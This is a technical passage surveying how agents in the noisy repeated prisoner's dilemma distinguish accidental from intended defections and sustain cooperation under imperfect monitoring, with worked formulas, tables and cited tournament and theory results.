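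With fixed intent, an observed defection is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely to come from a hostile partner as from a cooperative one, where ε is the error rate. An observed cooperation is less likely to come from a hostile partner by the same factor. After d defections and c cooperations, the odds that the partner is hostile are

prior odds × ((1 − ε)/ε)<sup>d − c</sup>.

In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 19 and the factor is 19. One cooperation exactly cancels one defection, so an agent that sees one of each is back at 5%.

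### A running test with two thresholds

The agent can therefore keep a score that starts at 0, rises by 1 with each defection and falls by 1 with each cooperation. It punishes when the score reaches an upper threshold and trusts the partner when the score reaches a lower one. In between, it keeps cooperating and collecting evidence. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test.

The table shows how the thresholds perform at an error rate of 5%. A false alarm is a cooperative partner that the agent punishes, and a missed defector is a hostile partner that it trusts.

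| Upper threshold | Lower threshold | False alarms | Missed defectors | Average rounds to judge a hostile partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.26% | 5.2% | 2.0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.28% | 0.28% | 2.2 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.015% | 0.015% | 3.3 |

Raising the upper threshold reduces false alarms, and lowering the lower one reduces missed defectors. Both changes delay the decision, and in the meantime the agent gets 0 points instead of 1 whenever it cooperates with a defector. Errors make the delay longer. At an error rate of 20%, thresholds of 2 and −2 give 5.9% false alarms, and getting back to about 0.4% takes thresholds of 4 and −4 and an average of 6.6 rounds.

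A partner that has earned trust may still turn hostile, so in a repeated game the agent has to restart the test each time it clears the partner, and errors can cause a false alarm in each new test. With thresholds of 2 and −1 and an error rate of 5%, a cooperative partner triggers a false alarm about once in 420 rounds, and a partner that turns hostile goes unpunished for about two rounds. Raising the upper threshold to 3 makes false alarms about twenty times rarer but delays punishment by one more round. At either setting, the agent never punishes a partner that defects once and then cooperates.

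The test also ignores the agent's own moves. If the agent defects by mistake and a tit-for-tat partner retaliates, the score rises even though the partner has no hostile intent. To avoid this, the agent needs to know how its partner normally responds.

### Learning the partner's rule

In *Accident or Intention*, Au and Nau (2006) judge a defection by whether it fits the partner's past behaviour. They borrow an example from the trenches of the First World War, where British and German soldiers had an informal truce. After a sudden salvo of shells, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet, apologised and blamed the Prussian artillery. The apology was believable because the German infantry had kept the peace until then.

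Their program, the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), starts by assuming that its partner plays tit-for-tat. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, describe how it then learns:

1. It records separately how the partner moves after each of the four outcomes of a round (CC, CD, DC and DD).
2. If the partner has responded to an outcome in the same way several times running, DBS treats that response as a fixed rule. Otherwise it estimates a probability of cooperation, giving recent rounds more weight.
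3. If the partner breaks a fixed rule, DBS counts a violation but continues to act as if the rule held. The next time the partner follows the rule, the count returns to zero.
4. If the count exceeds a limit, which was 4 in the most successful version, DBS concludes that the partner has changed its behaviour and starts learning new rules.

To choose a move, DBS looks 60 rounds ahead and picks the plan with the highest expected score, assuming that the partner's rules won't change. Against a tit-for-tat player, this means cooperating even after a defection. DBS therefore forgives only when forgiving raises its expected score. By the same calculation, it should defect against a partner once it has learned that the partner never retaliates.

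Averaging over many rounds is not always enough to deal with errors, because errors sometimes come in clusters. With a 10% error rate and 200 rounds, there is an 84% chance that errors will affect a partner's moves in two consecutive rounds at least once, and a 16% chance of three in a row. In the 2005 tournament, Au and Nau also entered a program that learned from weighted averages without looking for errors. It finished around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two.

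That tournament had 165 entries, 200 rounds per game and a 10% error rate. Players weren't told when an error had flipped a move, even one of their own, so a contrite player couldn't tell when it was at fault. The best version of DBS came third, and seven of the nine versions finished in the top ten.

| Program | Rank | Points per game | Mutual cooperation | Cooperated with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
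| DBS, best version | 3 | 408.0 | 54% | 15% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 30 | 388.4 | 55% | 20% |
| Tit-for-tat | 33 | 388.2 | 33% | 20% |

The last two columns cover only games against the 105 programs that did not belong to teams. DBS maintained cooperation about as well as tit-for-two-tats and lost fewer rounds to defectors.

Each of the two programs that finished above DBS had 19 teammates that gave up points to raise its score. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain that teammates can recognise each other by a pre-arranged sequence of opening moves. Au and Nau calculated average scores of 380 and 352 points for the two teams.

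How well DBS does when there are errors evidently depends on the tournament. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that DBS had the best median score in a later tournament with a 5% error rate, although it took six times as long to run as one of the strategies trained for such errors. It came 12th of 176 in the version without errors, according to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023). But *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), which compares 195 strategies over thousands of tournaments, found that DBS ranked highly only when there were no errors.

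DBS works best against partners that follow fixed rules. A partner that forgives at random has no fixed response to a defection, so DBS has to use averages instead. Au and Nau also chose their violation count for simplicity, and they suggest replacing it with a statistical test.

### Intentions as hidden states

Mahadew and Shock built a learning agent that tries to tell mistakes from intended defections. The agent observes the moves both players made, but the moves they intended are hidden. It knows the true error rate. After each round, it estimates what its partner intended by combining the observed moves with its expectation of what the partner would do.

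The expectation comes from a model that the agent learns during the game. For each combination of the players' previous intentions and its own next move, the agent counts how often each outcome followed. It adds 1 to every count so that it never treats an outcome as impossible. Because it counts inferred intentions rather than actual moves, a defection that it attributes to error has little effect on what it expects of the partner. The agent chooses plans partly for their expected payoff and partly for what they would reveal about the partner, an approach known as active inference. When it chose plans for expected payoff alone, it cooperated with tit-for-tat in at most a fifth of rounds at any substantial error rate.

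Let p be the learned probability that the partner will intend to cooperate after a round in which both agents cooperated. An agent judging a single defection should attribute it to error if p is greater than 1 − ε. In the opening example, p is 0.95 and ε is 0.05, so p is exactly at this threshold.

Over h rounds, Mahadew and Shock compare two explanations for k defections. Either the partner intended to cooperate throughout, which has a prior probability of p<sup>h</sup>, or it intended to defect throughout, to which they assign the remaining probability. The first is more likely as long as k is no greater than

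k* = ⌊½ (h + ln(p<sup>h</sup>/(1 − p<sup>h</sup>)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε))⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is the running test again, with a fixed number of rounds and a threshold set by the prior odds. For five rounds it gives:

| Error rate ε | Prior p | Value before rounding | Forgivable defections k* | Chance that cooperative intent lasts five rounds, p<sup>5</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
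| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.71 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 2.43 | 2 | 0.44 |

The agent can forgive two defections in both cases, but in the second the partner will more likely than not intend to defect at least once in the five rounds. Mahadew and Shock conclude that cooperation can fail even when agents are still good at telling errors from hostility, because hostile intent really has become common.

The formula is too lenient towards partners that defect only occasionally. It allows two defections in five rounds because the three cooperations make it unlikely that the partner always intends to defect, but both defections could still be deliberate. If the partner decides afresh each round with p = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, each defection is as likely to be deliberate as accidental, so the chance that both were accidents is one in four. Mahadew and Shock reported that including such mixed intentions doesn't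 lower the limit at the error rates where cooperation survives. But the table behind this claim starts from a limit of one defection in cases where their formula gives two.

They compared the agent with a similar one that treated every move as intended, in games of 5,000 rounds. They report that inferring intentions gave a consistent advantage against tit-for-tat. The advantage must be small, because in their tuning runs both agents averaged 2.57 points a round at an error rate of 10%. A player that tried to cooperate in every round would average 2.64. Both agents learned to exploit win-stay, lose-shift, but the one that inferred intentions scored slightly less because it expected cooperation and so took longer to discover that it could exploit this strategy.

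The effect was largest when two copies of the agent played each other. The table shows the values they had learned by round 500 and their rate of mutual cooperation over the whole game.

| Error rate | Learned p | p<sup>5</sup> | k* | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.79 | 2 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 0.61 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.26 | 2 | 25% |

Cooperation among the inferring agents collapsed between error rates of 0.10 and 0.15. It declined more gradually among agents that treated every move as intended, and these agents did better than the inferring agents after the collapse. The cooperation rate closely matched p<sup>5</sup>, but Mahadew and Shock caution that three data points can't establish a general relationship.

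### Defecting just below the threshold

These methods assume that a partner's moves reveal its intentions, but a partner that knows the test can choose moves that pass it. For example, suppose the running test has an upper threshold of 2 and restarts whenever it clears the partner. If the partner alternates between defection and cooperation and no errors occur, the score never rises above 1, so the partner can exploit the agent just as it would exploit tit-for-two-tats. Au and Nau note that a program called TESTER, which could defect every other move, beat tit-for-two-tats in Axelrod's second tournament. DBS may have a similar weakness because a single move that follows the rule erases the violation count, though its other checks might still catch such a partner.

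A longer window makes it harder to pass off intended defections as mistakes. An honest partner with a 5% error rate defects in about one round in twenty, far less often than a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting. The agent can count all defections in a window and set the limit so that an honest partner has at most a 1% chance of reaching it.

| Rounds in the window | Defections that trigger punishment | Highest rate that goes unpunished |
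|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20% |
| 100 | 12 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 68 | 6.7% |

With a window of 1,000 rounds, the partner can add fewer than two deliberate defections per hundred rounds to its accidental ones. But a partner that defects from the start gets away with 67 defections before it is caught, and if the continuation probability is 0.9, the game will probably end long before then. Long windows therefore suit long relationships in which no single defection does much harm.

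The agent can also keep the threshold secret, but a partner that plays many games with the agent or its copies can find it by experiment. Drawing a new threshold at random each time prevents this, since the partner then never knows whether its next defection will trigger punishment. A defection gains the partner 2 points, so it has no net benefit if the chance of triggering punishment multiplied by the points lost to that punishment is at least 2. Generous tit-for-tat meets this condition because it retaliates two thirds of the time and each retaliation takes 3 points from the partner. A punishment that takes 20 points would need to follow only one defection in ten.

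Punishing defections also hurts honest partners. If the agent responds to each defection separately and can't tell accidents from deliberate defections, it must give accidents the same expected penalty of 2 points. At a 5% error rate, an honest partner then loses at least 0.1 points a round, whether the punishments are mild and frequent or harsh and rare. The agent also has to punish some partners it believes are innocent.

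### When both agents are judging each other

An agent's conclusions about its partner also change what the partner does. Suppose A and B both use the running test with an upper threshold of 2 and punish for four rounds. A defects by mistake twice in a row, and B starts to punish. After two rounds of punishment, A is 95% sure that B is hostile, so it starts punishing B. When B finishes punishing and resumes the test, it sees A defecting on purpose and takes this as confirmation. Each agent is now right that the other is defecting on purpose, but neither realises that the conflict began by mistake.

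Mahadew and Shock attribute the collapse between their agents to this kind of feedback. An agent that retaliates after an error is defecting on purpose. Its partner correctly infers this, lowers its estimate of p and becomes quicker to retaliate. There was no sudden collapse against tit-for-tat, perhaps because it has no beliefs that could deteriorate in this way. Slower learning also helped. At a 5% error rate, agents that updated their model every 50 rounds cooperated in 82% of rounds, compared with 16% for agents that updated every five.

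A suspicion can also fade if an agent considers how the conflict might have started. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, model two groups whose members act in turn. Each member sees only a signal of the previous action, and a good action looks bad with probability π. A group is hostile with a small prior probability μ<sub>0</sub>. One misperception starts a series of bad actions, because each side responds to the other. A member that sees a bad signal in period t knows that a misperception in any earlier period could have caused it, so the probability that the other group is hostile is

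μ<sub>t</sub> = μ<sub>0</sub> / (μ<sub>0</sub> + (1 − μ<sub>0</sub>)(1 − (1 − π)<sup>t</sup>)).

When the prior probability that the other group is hostile (μ<sub>0</sub>) and the chance that a good action is misread as bad (π) are both 5%, an apparent bad action implies a 51% probability of hostility in period 1, 19% in period 5 and 12% in period 10. Once this probability is low enough, one group tries a good action, and peace returns unless the other group is hostile.

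This result doesn't carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma, because in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game a good action is the best reply to a good action. The result also depends on members having short memories. They don't know how the conflict began, and they don't accumulate evidence as Mahadew and Shock's agents do. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2023), Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analyse a repeated game in which players gradually learn about each other and conflict may spiral, persist or come and go.

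An agent with a full record can discount defections that it provoked. If B knows that A reciprocates, A's defections during and just after B's punishment are only weak evidence that A is hostile. DBS makes this distinction by learning separately how the partner responds to each outcome. Mahadew and Shock achieved a similar effect by having their agents start out expecting the partner to reciprocate. At an error rate of 15%, mutual cooperation rose from 26% to 71%, close to the 72% that would occur if both players always tried to cooperate. The expectation was reasonable in those games because the partner was a copy of the agent, but a hostile partner could exploit it by passing off its own defections as retaliation.

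## Punishment when signals are unreliable

An agent that uses the tests for distinguishing accidental from intended defections punishes a partner that is probably hostile. But when agents see only unreliable signals of each other's moves, they sometimes have to punish even though they are certain that nobody defected.

### Punishing bad luck

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel of firms that have agreed to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output. The price falls if a firm secretly produces more than agreed, but it also falls if demand is weak. The firms keep to the agreement while the price stays above a chosen level. When it drops below, they all compete for several periods and then return to the agreement.

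No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows it, so they all know that a low price means weak demand. They still fight a price war, because otherwise a firm could cheat, blame weak demand and go unpunished. An agent that judges intent would estimate the probability that its partner cheated. Here that probability is zero, so punishment has to depend on the signal alone. Each firm is willing to join the price war because it has seen the same price as the others and expects them to start competing too.

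The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that after each round A and B see the same signal, good or bad, but not each other's moves. Each player's points in a round depend only on its own move and the signal, so the player learns nothing more from them about its partner's move. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are now averages. Let p be the chance of a good signal when both cooperate, and q the chance when one of them defects. After a bad signal, the players start a punishment in which each loses an expected X points.

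A player that defects gains T − R points and raises the chance of a bad signal by p − q. The punishment deters defection if X is at least (T − R)/(p − q). But a bad signal also appears with probability 1 − p when both players cooperate, so each cooperative round costs them an expected (1 − p)X points. With the smallest X that works, the expected total divided by the expected number of rounds is

R − (T − R)(1 − p)/(p − q).

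This is the best that two players can do if they treat each other alike and don't randomise their moves. The punishment can't be worse than permanent mutual defection, which sets a minimum for δ. For example, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, X must be 5 points. Permanent defection lowers each later round's payoff by 1.5 points, from 2.5 to 1, so the players must expect at least 3.3 more rounds, which requires a δ of at least about 0.77.

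| Good signal if both cooperate (p) | Good signal after one defection (q) | Best average payoff | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 2.96 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | none |

In the last row, the punishments for bad luck cancel out the entire gain from cooperating, so the players do no better than by always defecting, whatever the value of δ. Because δ does not appear in the formula, once the players are patient enough to sustain cooperation, more patience doesn't raise their average payoff.

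At a higher δ, permanent defection is harsher than necessary. With p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, five rounds of mutual defection after each bad signal are enough to deter defection. Each player then expects 24.6 points in total, compared with 25 if they could set the length of the punishment exactly and 30 if cooperation never produced a bad signal.

Many signals, such as prices, take more than two values, so the players must choose which ones to punish. Pearce (1992), quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly usually wastes more, because the wider range distinguishes good conduct from bad less well. Suppose the bad signals in the second row come in two kinds. A "terrible" signal has a 1% chance if both players cooperate and a 20% chance after a defection, while a "poor" signal has a 9% chance if both cooperate and a 30%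 chance after a defection. If the players punish only terrible signals, their average rises from 2.5 to 2.89. But each punishment must then take away 10.5 points instead of 5, so δ has to be at least 0.85.

Randomising between cooperation and defection can also help. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows this for an example with p = 0.9, q = 0.8 and a 10% chance of a good signal when both players defect. If a player's partner defects, the player's own defection lowers the chance of a good signal from 80% to 10%, so it is much easier to detect than when the partner cooperates. Occasional defections therefore make the signals more informative. In the example, mutual defection gives 0, and randomising raises the best equal payoff from 1 to about 1.04. The gain is larger with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Steady cooperation is impossible in that case,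 but very patient players who each cooperate 84% of the time can average 1.43 points. However, they have to be exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they must know δ precisely.

### Judging many rounds together

The players can waste less by punishing less often. In a review strategy, an idea that goes back to Roy Radner in the 1980s, they cooperate for a fixed number of rounds, count the bad signals and punish only if there were too many. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, two cooperators expect 10 bad signals in 100 rounds and have less than a 0.1% chance of seeing more than 20. If one of them defected throughout, they would expect 50 bad signals.

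A player that defects only ten times will still usually pass this review, because those defections raise the expected count from 10 to just 14. Longer reviews allow a limit closer to the expected count, as do the longer windows that an agent can use to catch occasional defections. However, if the signals arrive one by one and the count is low near the end of a review, a player can defect in the remaining rounds without any risk of exceeding the limit.

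The second problem disappears if the players learn the signals only when the review is over. Suppose they review two rounds at a time and punish only if both signals were bad. Two cooperators then have a 1% chance of being punished, and a single defection raises it to 5%. To outweigh a gain of 2 points, the punishment must take away 50. Cooperators therefore still expect to lose half a point to punishment, but now every two rounds instead of every round, so their average rises from 2.5 to about 2.75. Patience therefore helps players who judge several rounds together, because δ has to be about 0.97 for them to have 50 points to lose.

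### Signals that identify the defector

A signal that is only good or bad doesn't show who defected, so a punishment has to hurt both players. If the signal also indicated who probably defected, the players could instead transfer points from that player to its partner.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which the folk theorem for patient players still holds when they all see the same unreliable signals. The main condition is that no deviation by one player produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by another. Four agents that pay into a shared pool and see only the total don't meet this condition, because the total falls by the same amount whoever withholds its share.

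Suppose A and B each have their own public signal, which is good with probability 0.9 if that player cooperates and 0.5 if it defects. As before, A must lose 5 points after a bad signal about A. If the players expect about 50 more rounds, they can spread this loss out by moving 0.1 points a round from A to B. For example, they might aim for 2.9 points each and, after a bad signal about A, change this to 2.8 for A and 3.0 for B by letting B defect now and then while A cooperates. This keeps the total at 5.8. They have to aim slightly below 3 points each because raising B's payoff above 3 would take more from A than B gains. If the players are more patient, the transfers per round are smaller and they can aim closer to 3.

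The theorem needs many different signals and players who may have to be extremely patient, as van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2013) point out in *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring*. They found that two signals and limited patience are enough in games where simultaneous use of a resource is so wasteful that players should take turns. The player whose turn it is already has the outcome it likes best, so only the others have a reason to deviate. With two players, that leaves one suspect. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game only if taking turns at defecting beats mutual cooperation. With T = 5 and S = 0, R would have to be below 2.5.

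### How much information is enough

Patience and good signals can partly replace each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that in any Nash equilibrium, the average gain that the players can deter satisfies

gain ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. If a signal is good with probability p under cooperation and q after a defection, detectability is (p − q)<sup>2</sup>/(p(1 − p)). With p = 0.9, this is 1.78 for q = 0.5 but only 0.11 for q = 0.8. Payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff varies over the course of the game, which matters because players can reward and punish each other only if payoffs differ between rounds.

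The limit holds whether signals are shared or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and then coordinates the players' moves. It grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ), whereas earlier limits grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ) itself. A punishment scheme can create very strong incentives in one round by making the future depend mainly on that round, but this weakens the incentives in other rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore limit the average strength of incentives over the whole game.

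They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, where a separate signal shows each player's move correctly with probability π. Their inequality implies that both players can cooperate in at most a fraction K/(1 + K) of rounds, with earlier rounds counting more, where

K = 2.5 × δ/(1 − δ) × (2π − 1)<sup>2</sup>/(π(1 − π)).

(The paper simplifies this to 1 − 1/K, which is slightly too strict but nearly the same when K is large.)

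| Accuracy of the signals (π) | Limit at δ = 0.9 | Limit at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 55% | 48% | 91% |
| 51% | 3% | 28% |

These are upper limits that players may not be able to reach. With one shared signal, p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, players can't sustain steady cooperation at any δ, although the general limit would allow patient players to cooperate a good deal. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. If each player has its own public signal, none of the signals is too rare, and detectability is large compared with 1 − δ, the players can reach nearly all payoffs that improve on the equilibria of a single round. Whether cooperation is possible therefore depends largely on the ratio of detectability to the stopping probability. If an interaction is half as likely to stop after each round, signals with about half the detectability are enough.

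### When each agent sees its own signal

Players who share a signal all know when to start punishing, even if the signal is wrong. Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues (2016) note in *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors* that when signals are private, players no longer agree on whom to punish or on when the punishment begins and ends.

Unreliable signals undermine grim trigger from the start. Suppose A and B both use it, and each has a 5% chance of misreading the other's move. In round one, A sees a defection. A knows that B's strategy begins with cooperation, so it concludes that it misread B's move. It also knows that B probably saw A cooperate and will cooperate again. If A punishes B, B will most likely see a defection and defect for ever.

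At δ = 0.9, A expects 14.0 points from round two onwards if it starts punishing and 20.7 if it goes on as if it had seen cooperation, so it prefers not to punish. But B can work this out too, and if A ignores defections in round one, B gains by defecting. With a shared signal, A would punish because it would expect B to defect in round two as well.

The difficulty is smaller if the players' signals nearly always agree, because a player that sees a bad signal can then be almost sure that its partner saw one too. According to *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017), several papers show that equilibria for shared signals remain equilibria when private signals are almost perfectly correlated, provided the strategies need only limited memory.

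If the signals are independent, the players can make them informative by randomly defecting some of the time at the start. A bad signal may then well be accurate, and a partner that has begun to defect will probably continue, so A has a reason to defect too. But after every round A has to work out what B has probably seen, what B believes A has seen, and how B will act on it. *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Olszewski, 2007) describes this inference as the main reason games with private signals have been so hard to analyse.

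### Keeping the partner indifferent

In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the other player has seen, so neither has to infer what the other observed. In 2002, Michele Piccione first used such equilibria for the prisoner's dilemma with private signals, and Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki found a much simpler construction.

Olszewski explains it with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In this game, defecting always gains a player 1 point, and the partner's cooperation is always worth 2 points to it. Each player sees the other's move correctly with probability π. It cooperates if it last saw cooperation, and defects with probability β if it last saw defection. A player that defects gains 1 point now. It also raises the chance that its partner sees a defection by 2π − 1, and with probability β the partner then withholds 2 points in the next round. The player is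 exactly indifferent if

1 = δ × (2π − 1) × β × 2.

With δ = 0.9 and π = 0.95, β is 0.62. B earns the same whether it cooperates or defects, so it is willing to follow the same rule towards A. Neither player has to decide whether a bad signal was an error. Each averages 1.94 points, close to the 2 they would get without errors.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating against a cooperator but only 1 point more against a defector, so a player's rule must also depend on the player's own last move. The table gives one set of probabilities that works for δ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of misreading a move.

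| A's last move | What A saw B do | A's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 100% |
| Cooperate | Defect | 18% |
| Defect | Cooperate | 98% |
| Defect | Defect | 57% |

When A is about to cooperate, B expects 28.9 points from that round on, and when A is about to defect, 25.9, whatever B does. Press and Dyson's strategies that fix a partner's payoff rely on the same principle. If both players begin by cooperating, they average 2.89 points. The formula for shared signals gives the same average with p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, so keeping the signals private does not lower the players' payoffs in this case.

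The approach works unusually well in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) worked out which payoffs belief-free equilibria can produce. They found that in most other games these equilibria fall short of a folk theorem, even when errors become very rare. For the prisoner's dilemma, they cite a result by Hitoshi Matsushima that even barely informative signals are enough for a folk theorem if the signals are independent and the players add a review phase.

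B's indifference is also fragile, because the probabilities in the table produce it at only one value of δ. At a slightly higher δ, B would strictly prefer to cooperate, and at a slightly lower one it would prefer to defect. Cavounidis and colleagues show that if strategies must be optimal for every sufficiently high δ, and private signals are independent, players must defect in every round of the prisoner's dilemma.

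Heller objects that a few newcomers who always defect can take over a population in which everyone else uses the strategy in the table. Against the original players, the newcomers do as well as anyone else, because that strategy makes every partner indifferent. Against each other, the newcomers earn 1 point a round, whereas an original player that meets a newcomer keeps trying cooperation and earns only about 0.57 points a round in a long game. The newcomers therefore do better overall and spread until everyone defects, and no other strategy can then displace them. Heller proves that every belief-free equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma other than constant defection has this weakness. The particular belief-based equilibria he examined also have it.

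For AI agents, this is a serious objection if operators copy whichever agents earn the most. It is weaker if nobody changes or replaces the agents. Heller leaves open whether some undiscovered strategy could make cooperation stable with independent signals and no communication.

People do not seem to play belief-free strategies either. Heller cites an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama (2013) on the prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals, in which participants retaliated more severely when the signals were more accurate. Indifference requires less severe retaliation as accuracy rises, because a player that is more likely to notice a defection can punish it less often. In Olszewski's example, β falls from 0.93 to 0.62 as accuracy rises from 80% to 95%.

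Shigenaka and colleagues found a simpler punishment for games that offer a third action. It gives a player the same payoff as cooperating but takes α points from its partner. A player uses it for one round after it sees a defection and otherwise cooperates. Each player sees one of three signals, one for each action, and each of the two wrong signals has probability ε. A defection therefore raises the chance of punishment from ε to 1 − 2ε, and the threat works if

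α ≥ (T − R)/(δ(1 − 3ε)).

With the usual payoffs, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, α must be at least 2.6 points, and at that value the players average 2.88 points. Because this condition is an inequality, they don't have to know δ exactly. They can even cooperate at δ = 0.4, where grim trigger fails even without errors, as long as the action does 5.9 points of damage. But players can rarely harm a partner without losing points themselves. The punisher also has no reason to prefer this action to cooperating, so a player that never punishes does just as well.

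### Exchanging reports

Agents with private signals can try to turn them into shared ones by telling each other what they saw. This works only if the reports are truthful, and the agents may have reasons to lie. Suppose that whenever B reports a defection by A, A has to cooperate for a round while B defects. B then earns 5 points instead of 3, so it will report defections that never happened. If both players instead defect after a report, B loses 2 points a round, so it will not report real defections.

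Heller describes the solution in several papers from 1998 onwards. Players regularly announce their signals, sometimes after a delay, and the equilibrium makes each player's payoff independent of its own report, so no player has a reason to lie. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, B's report could start a punishment in which A cooperates while B defects in half the rounds, and both defect in the other half. B averages 3 points, the same as under mutual cooperation, while A averages 0.5. With three agents, the punishment can be less wasteful, because a report by B can move points from A to C without changing B's payoff.

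These equilibria are more stable than the belief-free ones because players are indifferent only about what they report and strictly prefer to cooperate when the agreement requires it. A newcomer that defects therefore loses points, and one that lies gains nothing. The papers assume that the reports themselves arrive without errors.

Comparing reports can also reveal defections that neither player could detect alone. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) studies the role of communication when signals are private. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that cases where a player's action affects the signals taken together much more than those its partner sees are important in its analysis. Suppose A and B are each equally likely to see a high or a low number. Their numbers match 95% of the time if both players cooperate, but only half the time if one defects. B learns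 nothing about A from its own number, but comparing the two numbers gives it good evidence of whether A defected.

In this example, if B has cooperated, its number will probably match A's. Lying about it would probably create a mismatch, which would look like a defection. B therefore strictly prefers to tell the truth, as long as A is truthful too and a mismatch is bad for B.

### Large groups

In a large group, each agent's actions may affect the signals too little for any punishment to deter defection. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, make this precise with differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect personal data by limiting how much one person's entry in a database can change the probability of any published result. Here the entry is a player's action and the result is what the players observe.

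Suppose that when one player changes its action, the probability of any set of signals rises at most by a factor of e<sup>a</sup> plus a further amount b. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the future can then deter a player only from deviations that gain at most

(a + b) × δ/(1 − δ).

A deviation hardly changes what others see, so it hardly changes how they will act, and the player could lose at most δ/(1 − δ) points in later rounds because of it. When a + b is small, the players must behave in every round almost as they would in a single encounter.

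For example, suppose a platform with n agents publishes the actions of 10 agents chosen at random after each round. Here a is 0 and b is 10/n. If an agent gains 0.4 by defecting, on the scale from 0 to 1, and δ is 0.9, no punishment can sustain steady cooperation among more than 225 agents. At δ = 0.99, the limit is 2,475. These limits hold even if the platform publishes the agents' names, because most defectors are not observed.

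The result requires the players' patience to stay fixed as the group grows, whereas the positive theorems fix the group and make the players more patient. It also requires each player's influence on the signals to shrink as the group grows, as it does when everyone sees only an average with a constant amount of noise. Finally, players must not learn more from their own payoffs than from the signals, which is plausible only if each agent has little effect on any other. If a platform keeps a separate record of each agent's conduct, with the same error rate however many agents there are, an agent's influence on its own record doesn't shrink and the argument no longer applies.

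Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Repeated games with many players* compares the discount rate, which measures players' impatience, with the amount of information that signals can carry per player. In a game that ends at random, the discount rate corresponds to the stopping probability. When noise affects each player independently, cooperation is impossible if the information per player is much smaller than the discount rate. A platform that doubles its number of agents would have to double the information it collects to keep the same amount per agent.

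Pai and colleagues note that harmful equilibria also disappear in large groups. In their version of Green and Porter's market, each firm affects the price less as the number of firms grows. With enough firms, the threat of a price war no longer deters firms from producing more than the cartel's target, and the cartel fails.

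## Agents that learn to punish by reinforcement

People designed most of the punishments described so far, as well as the tests that compare a partner's conduct with a cooperative policy. An agent trained by reinforcement has to learn from its own payoffs that punishing is worthwhile, and ordinary training often ends in mutual defection before the agent learns this.

### Why independent learners defect

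An independent learner adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff and treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues credit Sandholm and Crites with first showing, in 1996, that two such learners end in mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Sandholm and Crites's agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating each action's long-run payoff in each situation and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

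Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found the same in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, using agents that adjust their probabilities of cooperating in small steps that raise their own expected payoff. With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, pairs of these agents averaged −1.98 points a round over 50 training runs, almost exactly the −2 that each agent gets when both defect.

A small example with the usual payoffs shows why. Suppose A and B both begin by tossing a coin every round, and δ is 0.96. Cooperating once instead of defecting costs B 1.5 points on average. It can pay only if it makes A more likely to cooperate in the next round, which would be worth 3.5 points to B on average. Let r be how much more likely A is to cooperate after B has cooperated than after B has defected. B's learning moves it towards cooperation only if

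0.96 × 3.5 × r > 1.5,

which requires r to be above 0.45. But a player that tosses a coin has an r of 0, so B learns to defect.

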